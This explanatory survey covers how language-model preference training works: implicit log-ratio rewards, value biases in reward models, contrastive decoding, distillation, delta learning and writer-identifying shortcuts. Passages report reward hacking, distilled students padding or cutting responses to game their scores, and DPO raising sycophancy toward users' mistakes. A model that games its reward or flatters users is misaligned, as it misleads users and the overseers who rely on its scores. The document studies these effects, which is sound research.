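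In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured these terms on real responses. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, about 11.3 million tokens. For every token, the researchers subtracted the base version's log-probability from the tuned version's. They then used fixed rules to pick out a style group (discourse wording, answer labels and markdown) and a mathematical group (numbers, operators, variables, technical terms and logical expressions).

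The average absolute log-ratio was 4.1 times as large for style tokens as for mathematical ones. However, the solutions contained only about 0.6 million style tokens, compared with 4.7 million mathematical ones. Multiplying these counts by the averages suggests that mathematical tokens still contributed roughly twice as much to the total as style tokens. Style tokens could well contribute a larger share in ordinary conversation, where few tokens belong to a calculation.

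Among individual words, tuning most increased the probability of non-formatting words, including "suppose", "maybe", "try" and "strategy", which can open a new line of reasoning. It lowered the probability of others, including "straightforward" but also "verify", which a developer is unlikely to want to discourage. The log-ratio is the same whether a "maybe" introduces a real alternative or is a verbal habit.

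The mix of presentation and reasoning in a log-ratio depends on the stage of training. In *The Imitation Game*, supervised fine-tuning shifted words that concerned what to say, how to present it and how to reason. Reinforcement learning shifted words that had more to do with calculating, keeping track of constraints and making decisions. A log-ratio that spans only reinforcement learning would probably contain less presentation than one that spans both stages.

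### Love, freedom and bold type

Probability differences can also reflect values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" These were explicit reward models built from two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

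A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the two families differ in general. It used ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights, 54 versions of the prompt, and word lists from psychology. One list covers "agency", or pursuing individual goals (e.g. "success" and "skills"), and another "communion", or forming and keeping relationships (e.g. "love" and "friends").

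When prompted for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama average was 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

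Half of the prompts asked for the worst thing instead, which provides a control. If a reward model's scores reflected what the words stand for, rather than a preference for the words themselves, the order should reverse. It did reverse for agency and communion, but the results for five lists of moral words were less clear. Llama ranked authority words higher under both kinds of prompt, and Gemma did the same with loyalty and sanctity words, so those differences may reflect a preference for the words themselves.

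Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities of two ordinary language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The difference appeared in both the pretrained and tuned versions, so it predates tuning. A log-ratio between a Gemma model and a Llama model includes this difference. A log-ratio between a base model and its own tuned version cancels any leaning that is equally strong in both, leaving only what tuning changed, and much of that can be style.

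#### Weighting the log-ratio

To find the largest differences between two models, one could compute the log-ratio of every token in the vocabulary and sort the results. In practice, this puts junk at the top. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ in one model and 10⁻¹² in the other has a log-ratio of 11.5, three times that of the bold marker in the earlier example, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p and q for the probabilities that the first and second models give a token, the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR) is

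MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores less than a millionth. The bold marker scores 0.76 and the word "consent" scores 0.10, so the weighting removes noise from rare tokens but still gives formatting a much higher score than the word.

To check the measure, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the copy and the original. Four placed all ten words in the top ten when the test used the same chat format as the training. Without that format, MWLR and a version weighted by q alone tied for best. The researchers chose MWLR because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. The check shows that MWLR can find planted words, but not that it can separate values from formatting, since the researchers planted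 no formatting.

#### What the scores contain

The researchers mainly compared the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the prompt about the greatest thing ever. The score is positive when Llama gives the token a higher probability than Gemma does, and negative when Llama gives it a lower one. They repeated the comparison with two larger Gemma models.

| Model compared with Llama 3.2 3B | "Freedom" | "Love" | Bold marker |
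|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

In the first row, the bold marker's score is the furthest from zero of all 85,517 tokens compared, slightly further than that of "Freedom" and also further than that of "Love". The second-highest token on Llama's side is "That", at 0.295, which probably starts a full sentence rather than a one-word answer. So although the question was chosen to bring out values, two of the four largest differences between these models concern the form of the answer.

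This test measures only the first token of the answer, so formatting can also hide content. If Gemma 2 2B puts its answer in bold, the first token is the bold marker and "Love" comes second. The larger Gemma models rarely begin with the marker, and their scores for "Love" are further from zero, which is consistent with bold type masking part of the preference in the 2B model.

The difference in values nevertheless held across model sizes. Christian and colleagues compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion, making 21 pairs. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. But the prominence of bold type depended on which Gemma model was in the pair.

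These pairs show that a log-ratio can mix formatting with values. But each pair consists of two tuned models from different families, so they don't show how much formatting a reward made from a base model and its own tuned version would contain. Fang and colleagues' measurements provide more direct evidence on that question.

#### How long the difference lasts

The researchers also trained their own explicit reward models from the tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. One pair of models was trained on about 77,000 preference comparisons. The gap between these two models in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

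With a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference. When they started from Qwen2.5 3B, whose reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, its gap with the other two remained even with the largest amount of data.

An explicit reward model can therefore inherit differences between language models too, even though it computes no log-ratio. The experiment tracked only words for values, so it does not show how long an inherited preference for bold type would last.

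### Why implicit rewards depend on exact words

The bold marker is one case where wording changes a response's reward but not its meaning. Razin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models that shared a language model, data and loss, and worked out why this should happen more with implicit rewards. They calculated how one small training step on a preference pair, with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, changes the reward of another response y. To make this tractable, they assumed that only the final layer learns, so the network's internal representation of a text, a list of numbers h, stays fixed.

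For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

h(y) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The words of the responses matter only through h. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains reward too.

For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in y and one in y⁺, minus a similar sum for y⁻. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations of the text before the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient:

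ρ = (1 if the two tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + s

Here p₁ is the probability of y's token in the context of y⁺, and p₂ is the probability of y⁺'s token in the context of y. The overlap between the two next-token distributions, s, is the sum over the vocabulary of the product of each token's probabilities under the two distributions.

Suppose the next word in both contexts is "great" or "excellent", each with probability 0.5. Then s = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the chosen and new responses both use "great", ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the chosen response uses "great" and the new response uses "excellent", ρ = −0.5. When the contexts are similar, training on "great" therefore lowers the reward of "excellent" by as much as it raises the reward of "great".

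Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for one-token responses. Under the same assumption, an implicit reward model never learns to rank tokens that were absent from its training data, so its accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their representations are suitably arranged.

#### Paraphrases and translations

In a first experiment, the researchers used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rewards for the paraphrases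 in the wrong direction, as the formula allows.

The second experiment, which was closer to practice, used six tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. In one setting, the reward models learned from UltraFeedback. The researchers tested them on new responses from that dataset, on versions reworded by GPT-4.1 (paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish), and on different subjects (mathematics and code). In the other setting, the reward models learned from mathematics problems, so the change of wording was a different set of mathematics responses, and the change of subject was chat and code.

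| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Changed subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics setting supports the theory most clearly. Explicit and implicit models were equally accurate on familiar data, but rewording reduced the implicit models' accuracy almost to chance. The UltraFeedback results are less clear. The explicit models were more accurate on the reworded responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test already involves new wording for familiar kinds of content, which would explain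 why the implicit models did poorly there too.

When the subject changed, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. Those trained on UltraFeedback scored about 10 points higher on mathematics and code. The researchers leave the reason open. Sensitivity to exact words is therefore a specific weakness that does not make implicit rewards worse in every use.

#### A rival explanation

Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because their task is harder. Raising a response's reward also raises its probability, so an implicit reward model might have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

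Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model, to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When asked to write routes, the implicit model produced no valid ones.

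The log-ratio can rank a correct route above an invalid one even when the tuned model will almost never write the correct route. If tuning raises the correct route's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion, its log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. An invalid route whose probability has not changed has a log-ratio of 0.

The implicit models in these experiments learned from preference pairs, so the argument about training steps applies directly to a DPO checkpoint and the reference model it started from. It applies less directly to two checkpoints separated by supervised fine-tuning, although their log-ratio is also a sum over exact tokens.

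### Decoding and training with a log-ratio

Despite these weaknesses, log-ratios carry information about quality. *Dr. SoW* (2024) built reward functions from 221 pairs of existing models, dividing a response's probability under the stronger model by its probability under the weaker one. The further apart the two models were in alignment, the better the reward did on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses.

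Developers can use such a signal without training a reward model. One way is contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing two models while the text is being written. *Contrastive decoding* in its original 2023 form paired a strong model with a weak one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) instead pairs a small model with its own earlier checkpoint, then uses the resulting text to train a larger model. At each position, a candidate token v receives the score

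(1 − α) · log(π_tuned(v) / π_ref(v)) + α · log π_tuned(v)

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary decoding from the tuned model, and α = 0 leaves only the log-ratio. The experiments used α = 0.5 for a Qwen model and α = 0.4 for a Llama model, and always took the token with the highest score.

Suppose the tuned model assigns a probability of 0.50 to a plain word and 0.40 to the bold marker. Greedy decoding would choose the plain word. If the base model assigns them 0.80 and 0.01, then with α = 0.5 the plain word scores −0.58 and the marker 1.39, so contrastive decoding opens bold type. It would do so every time these probabilities occurred, whereas sampling from the tuned model would do so 40% of the time.

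The method excludes any token whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the top candidate's. Like mixture weighting, this removes tokens that nobody would write, but it keeps the bold marker, whose probability is 0.40 compared with 0.50 for the top candidate.

#### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalisation

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Tune a small model with DPO, keeping the checkpoint from before this step. Both checkpoints are already assistants, so their log-ratio mainly contains what DPO changed.
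2. Write a response to each prompt by contrastive decoding between the two checkpoints.
3. Train a larger model to imitate these responses.
4. Train the larger model further with DPO, using the contrastive response as the chosen one and the larger model's own ordinary response as the rejected one.

No rater compares the responses in step 4. The label follows from how each response was made, as it does when two different models write the responses in a preference pair.

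*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* justifies contrastive decoding by arguing that ordinary samples from a small model are noisy, meaning low in quality, and that a larger model that imitates them learns their faults. The results are consistent with this. When Qwen2.5 7B imitated ordinary responses from the tuned 3B model, its average score on two chat benchmarks rose only from 35.2 to 35.9. Imitating contrastive responses raised the score to 48.0, and the final DPO step raised it to 52.7. But these scores measure which answers a judge chooses, and the study doesn't measure noise separately, so the gains could also come from a more consistent style.

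Both benchmarks have a second score that adjusts for presentation, AlpacaEval 2 for length and Arena-Hard for style. The gains over the original larger models, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Larger model | Benchmark | Gain in raw win rate | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval 2 (length) | 21.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard (style) | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 (length) | 13.1 | 10.2 |
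| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard (style) | 18.1 | 18.9 |

Adjusting for length removes half of Qwen's gain on AlpacaEval 2, while the adjustments change Llama's results much less. Most of the improvement remains in three of the four comparisons, but the part that comes from presentation can be large and depends on the model.

The study concludes that length does not explain the benefit, because the contrastive responses had similar lengths regardless of α. But that comparison covers only the text generated by the small models, not the larger models' responses after training. Formatting can also change while length stays the same.

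Two published examples show both kinds of change. The original Llama model answered "Who wears short shorts?" with a one-line joke, and both trained versions answered with numbered lists. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the original Qwen model wrote a paragraph that wrongly named hexamethylenediamine, an ingredient of nylon. The trained versions named the right ingredient, but they also switched to lists with headings. Preferring the new Kevlar answer is reasonable, but doing so rewards the lists along with the correction.

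#### Distillation and scaled rewards

Log-ratios also appear in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model's probabilities supply a score for every token. The usual aim is to bring the student's distribution close to the teacher's. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is the standard reinforcement learning objective in another form. Adding and subtracting log π_ref inside the average leaves its value unchanged and turns the aim into

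maximise E[log(π_teacher / π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to a reference model's, and β is 1. Yang and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor λ. With λ above 1, the best student differs from the reference in the same direction as the teacher, but by more.

The table shows the result for the earlier example, with each choice simplified to yes or no. It gives the probability under the best student.

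| Choice | Reference | Teacher (λ = 1) | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold marker | 1% | 40% | 66% | 84% |
| "Consent" | 20% | 30% | 33% | 36% |

In the experiments, the students were copies of Qwen3 4B, and the teachers were versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. With λ = 1.25, the students outperformed their teachers, scoring 48.0% against 46.0% on mathematics and 62.1% against 61.2% on code. With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens whose log-ratio was very large because of some bias. *REOPD* (2026) also warns that multiplying every log-ratio by the same factor can amplify extreme values.

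A reward that gives a lot of weight to style can still teach a student to solve more problems. In ordinary distillation, each update depends on the log-ratio of teacher to student, which Fang and colleagues found to be 3.5 times as large for style tokens as for mathematical ones. They replaced it with the student's log-ratio to its own base model, and kept only the terms whose direction matched the teacher's preference. This lowered the ratio of style to mathematics from 4.1 to 3.1, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 7.8 to 10.4 points higher than with ordinary distillation.

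The log-ratio can compare two models other than the student. *D²-OPD* (2026) describes a method that rewards the student with the teacher's log-ratio to its own earlier checkpoint, while keeping the student close to its own starting point. The student's reward then reflects whatever changed in the teacher during tuning.

### Length and the token that ends a response

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the length of the response. When the tuned model writes the text, the average log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This is never negative, so each additional token raises the reward or leaves it unchanged on average. When the reference model writes the text, the average log-ratio is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to lose reward.

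*LaSeR* (2025) shows the first case in practice. A reasoning model wrote 32 solutions to one competition problem, and the researchers tracked the sum of its log-ratios to a base model. In every solution, the sum rose as the number of tokens grew, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions to such problems are usually longer than right ones, so the total is a poor guide to correctness.

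This may also explain why students in Yang and colleagues' experiments wrote longer responses when trained with λ above 1. With λ = 1, their responses were about as long as their teachers'. The researchers suggest that length bias in the implicit reward may have caused the increase.

When the student is one of the two models, its responses can become too long or too short. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that add filler after a mistake, which can improve a bad total score without fixing the reasoning. Others stop early, keeping the good score from their first few tokens and avoiding the risky later steps.

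Probabilities can also differ for the purely incidental reason that a base model and a tuned one may use different special tokens to end a response. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) studied distillation from tuned teachers into base students with this mismatch. The teacher hardly ever writes the student's stopping token, so the token's log-ratio of teacher to student probability is strongly negative. Training therefore makes the student less and less likely to stop, and its responses keep getting longer.

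Treating the teacher's and student's stopping tokens as a single action when computing the probabilities solved the problem, and response lengths returned to the teacher's level. Adding the teacher's stopping token to the list of tokens that end generation did not solve it, because the reward still penalised the student's stopping token.

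## What does a reward model learn from pairs written by different models?

If one model wrote most of the chosen responses in a set of preference pairs and another wrote most of the rejected ones, a reward model trained on those pairs can predict the labels by identifying the writer from length, formatting and frequently used words. Its input never includes a log-ratio between two checkpoints, and doesn't need to include the writer's name.

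### A shortcut that predicts labels better than quality does

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. The strong model wrote the chosen response in 900 pairs. Because of labeling mistakes, the chosen response is actually better in only 750. If these two properties are independent, the pairs divide as follows.

| | Chosen response is better | Chosen response is worse |
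|---|---|---|
| Strong model wrote it | 675 | 225 |
| Weak model wrote it | 75 | 25 |

Suppose a reward model can give a bonus for quality, for sounding like the strong model, or for both. Training sets the bonuses to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss.

| What the reward depends on | Best bonus | Loss | Labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.693 | 50% |
| Quality | 1.1 | 0.562 | 75% |
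| Writer | 2.2 | 0.325 | 90% |
| Both | 1.1 for quality, 2.2 for writer | 0.277 | 90% |

Learning to recognise the writer lowers the reward model's loss by 0.37, compared with 0.13 for learning to recognise quality. Once the reward model has learned to recognise the writer, learning quality as well lowers the loss by only another 0.05 and changes no predictions. In all 300 pairs where the weak model wrote the better response, the trained reward model still scores the strong model's response higher.

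Which model wrote a response is some evidence of its quality, since the strong model wrote the better response in 700 of the 1,000 pairs. Relying on that evidence becomes a problem when the reward model scores responses that all come from one policy, as in reinforcement learning. Some of those responses still sound more like the strong model than others, and the reward model adds 2.2 to a response's score for sounding like the strong model but only 1.1 for being better.

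### How developers come to pair different writers

The most common way to build preference pairs is to have several models answer the same prompts and a judge decide which answers are better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) cites UltraFeedback as an example. The same model can write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another. Knowing which model wrote a response therefore helps predict its label only to the extent that the judge favours some models over others, whether for their quality or their style.

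Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) pairs a model with its own past. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for training models, sets out the procedure:

1. Take the prompts and example responses from supervised fine-tuning.
2. Have the current checkpoint answer the same prompts.
3. Mark the example response as chosen and the checkpoint's response as rejected, and train with the DPO loss.
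4. Make the trained model the new reference model, and repeat.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced a method in which the example is always labeled better than the old checkpoint's response, so the writer predicts every label. The reward that best explains these labels is the log-ratio of a response's probability under the source of the examples to its probability under the old checkpoint. This reward includes any difference in style that remains between the two. It shrinks as the model gets closer to the examples, and disappears if they become indistinguishable. The paper reports that the first round did about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new preference pairs, and that the next round did better than DPO on most of the test datasets.

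Delta learning, which Olmo 3 used, pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, normally from the same model family. It supplied only part of Olmo 3's preference data. Blank and colleagues report that, for the 7B instruct model, 125,000 pairs came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Another 125,000 came from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the preferred and rejected responses. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

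### How much a single feature gives away

Curci and colleagues derived a formula for how well one surface feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. Let f_C be the share of the chosen writer's responses that have the feature, for example a markdown header, and f_R the share for the rejected writer. Someone who sees only the feature guesses that the response with it was chosen, and flips a coin if both or neither have it. The guess is then right with probability

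½ + ½ · (f_C − f_R)

If the chosen writer uses headers in 80% of its responses and the rejected writer in 30%, headers alone predict 75% of the labels, as many as quality did in the imaginary dataset. If the rejected writer uses headers more often, favoring the response without headers works equally well. More pairs from the same writers don't help, because the gap in their header use stays the same.

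An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the chosen writer uses headers in 70% of its maths answers and 30% of its chat answers, and the rejected writer does the reverse. With equal amounts of maths and chat, headers predict nothing overall. But within each subject, their presence or absence predicts 70% of the labels, and a reward model can learn this pattern because it can easily distinguish maths from chat.

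When a pool of models writes the answers, the relevant quantity is the average gap over all pairs. This average falls to zero if the feature is unrelated to what the judge rewards. If stronger models in the pool also tend to write longer answers, some of the gap remains however large the pool is.

Curci and colleagues measured these gaps using the prompts from a dataset made for OLMo 2 1B. The dataset's original responses came from a pool of models and a judge, so they had single pairs of models answer the prompts again.

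| Chosen writer | Rejected writer | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with judge | Pool with judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |

Length helps a lot in identifying which model wrote a response in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but it doesn't help in the OLMo 2 pair. Other features can still identify the writer. On school mathematics problems, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 11 style features other than length, such as bold type and hash signs. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length difference and 100% on another pair that they picked as an extreme case. Guessing would give 50%.

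### Does the contrast teach quality?

Delta learning is the idea that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses, even if both are worse than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this on the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B. When the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 checkpoint, which was trained on chosen responses from far stronger models.

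When Llama 3.2 3B wrote the chosen responses, the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose by 5.5 points. Imitation cannot explain the gain, because Llama 3.2 3B is worse at this test than the model trained on its responses. Learning to work step by step might raise the score, but bold type alone should not, since the score depends on correct answers.

Ettinger and colleagues found something similar with Olmo 3. Replacing the models in the older OLMo 2 pool with better ones brought no improvement, and the judged pairs helped only after the developers widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Delta-learning pairs and judged pairs improved different skills, and a mixture of the two worked best. Before filtering, both kinds were also biased toward longer responses. The chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of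 the delta-learning pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs.

Curci and colleagues got a less favourable result. They trained the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on the original judged pairs and on versions in which the same two models wrote every pair. The judged pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. When they trained six models from other families, the judged pairs improved all six on average, but pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B made half of them worse.

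The single-pair labels were nevertheless easier to learn. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, was about 27% higher for them than for the judged pairs. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the models got better at predicting the label without getting better at the tasks. Part of the gap comes from the judge's inconsistent decisions, which no model can predict. The study also didn't remove the style features and retrain, so it doesn't prove that those features caused the poor results.

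As an indirect test, the researchers increased the number of writers without adding a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each pair, they drew the two writers from different tiers and marked the higher tier's response as chosen. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Model trained | Single pairs of writers | Nine writers |
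|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models improved more with nine writers, though all remained well below the results with judged pairs. The writer still determines every label in this design, but a reward model would have to recognise nine writers and learn their order. No single feature separates all the chosen responses from all the rejected ones.

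Using more than one model to write responses does not help if the label can still be predicted from which model wrote each one. *More is Less* (2025) studied safety training in which GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the others. The trained model seemed to learn how GPT-4o's style differed from its own rather than what makes a response safe. It did worse than a model trained only on its own responses, ranked by a reward model, where the writer is always the same and so can't be used to predict the label.

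Blank and colleagues' work on sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, provides the most direct evidence that models learn from the contrast between the writers. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time, and this rose to 35% after DPO on the delta-learning pairs. Training on the same responses with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

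The pairs mostly favored responses that did not agree with the user's mistakes. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the rejected responses matter too. Training on only the judged half of the pairs also produced less than half of the increase.

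Sycophancy is a substantive difference rather than an incidental one, because giving in to the user changes the answer. But training on the contrast between two writers can presumably transfer verbal habits in the same way as mathematical skill, which would explain why delta learning helps in one study and not in another. The studies used different prompts, writers and trained models, and the balance between useful and useless differences probably varied.

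### Reward models that recognise the writer

When people compare two anonymous responses, their votes carry information about the model that wrote them, even though the voters don't intend to favor a particular model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* using two datasets of human preferences. In PRISM, up to four responses to a user's opening message came from a pool of 21 models, while all the responses in Community Alignment came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

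The researchers trained small explicit reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, with every preference pair included in 20 of them. They then compared the probability of predicting each pair correctly with and without that pair in the training data. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation, and a large value means the reward model gets the pair right only by remembering it.

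They then trained a separate network to predict these numbers from the features of each pair and calculated how much each group of features contributed. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution for PRISM.

| Group of features | Pair in training data | Pair held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
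| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Which models wrote the responses mattered most in all three columns. The reward models never received the models' names, so they must have relied on traits of the text. They learned a ranking of the 21 models that carried over to new pairs and closely matched the users' own ranking (rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). On held-out pairs, they predicted much worse when the user preferred the response of a low-ranked model. They got such pairs right mainly by memorising them.

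This is close to what happens in the imaginary dataset, where the reward model fails on the 300 pairs in which the weak model did better. It is also partly reasonable, because a model that users usually prefer is probably better on average. The study measures associations and doesn't test the effect of changing any feature. Together, the features explained about half of the variation in the held-out predictions. Repeating the study with a larger reward model (3 billion weights instead of 1 billion) gave much the same ranking of features.

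Using one model to write all the responses removed this shortcut but left others. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorised the preferences of users with at most a secondary education. Those users came almost entirely from a second round of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned something about how the researchers collected the data.

### What a dataset can measure and what people prefer

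The two datasets differ even before anyone votes because their responses come from different sources. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the votes. If both responses in every pair use bullet points, the votes can't show whether people like bullet points.

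Their method finds both without a list of features drawn up in advance:

1. Turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It describes each pair with about four active features out of 32.
3. Show a language model some pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the difference in words. Keep the description only if it matches the feature on other pairs.
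4. Estimate how each feature is related to the votes, with the difference in length held constant.

The last step uses a logistic regression, in which the probability that response A wins is

σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β shows how much the feature counts. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

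Steps 1 to 3, which don't use the votes, showed that responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic and values, such as luxury against budget travel. Community Alignment asked a single model for answers with diverse values, whereas PRISM relied on many models for variety.

In votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in the dataset. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and users usually chose the response that complied. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, helping with violent or illegal requests instead lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the reward model on contradictory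 votes about harmful requests.

These features predict votes moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over seven datasets, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the features with a different embedding model and found that many were near-duplicates. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a feature's description.

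#### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes, and it chose the right response in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned to prefer the wrong responses. The researchers then reversed the labels of 1,000 of the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and its performance on the rest of the test changed by no more than the margin of error.

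Refusal is a substantive feature of a response, so this mainly corrects which responses the reward model scores highly. But the feature doesn't separate the decision to refuse from the words used to do it, so a reward model could improve on the test by learning to give apologies higher scores.

### Surface clues in RewardBench 2

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for such clues in RewardBench 2 itself. A language model proposed surface patterns and wrote each as a short program that returns yes or no for any text. *UNMASK* ran these programs on the benchmark, kept the patterns that were significantly related to the label, and checked them again on held-out data.

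The table lists some of the patterns with their odds ratios. An odds ratio of 6 means that the odds of being rejected (or chosen) are six times as high for a response with the pattern as for one without it.

| Part of the test | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
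| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
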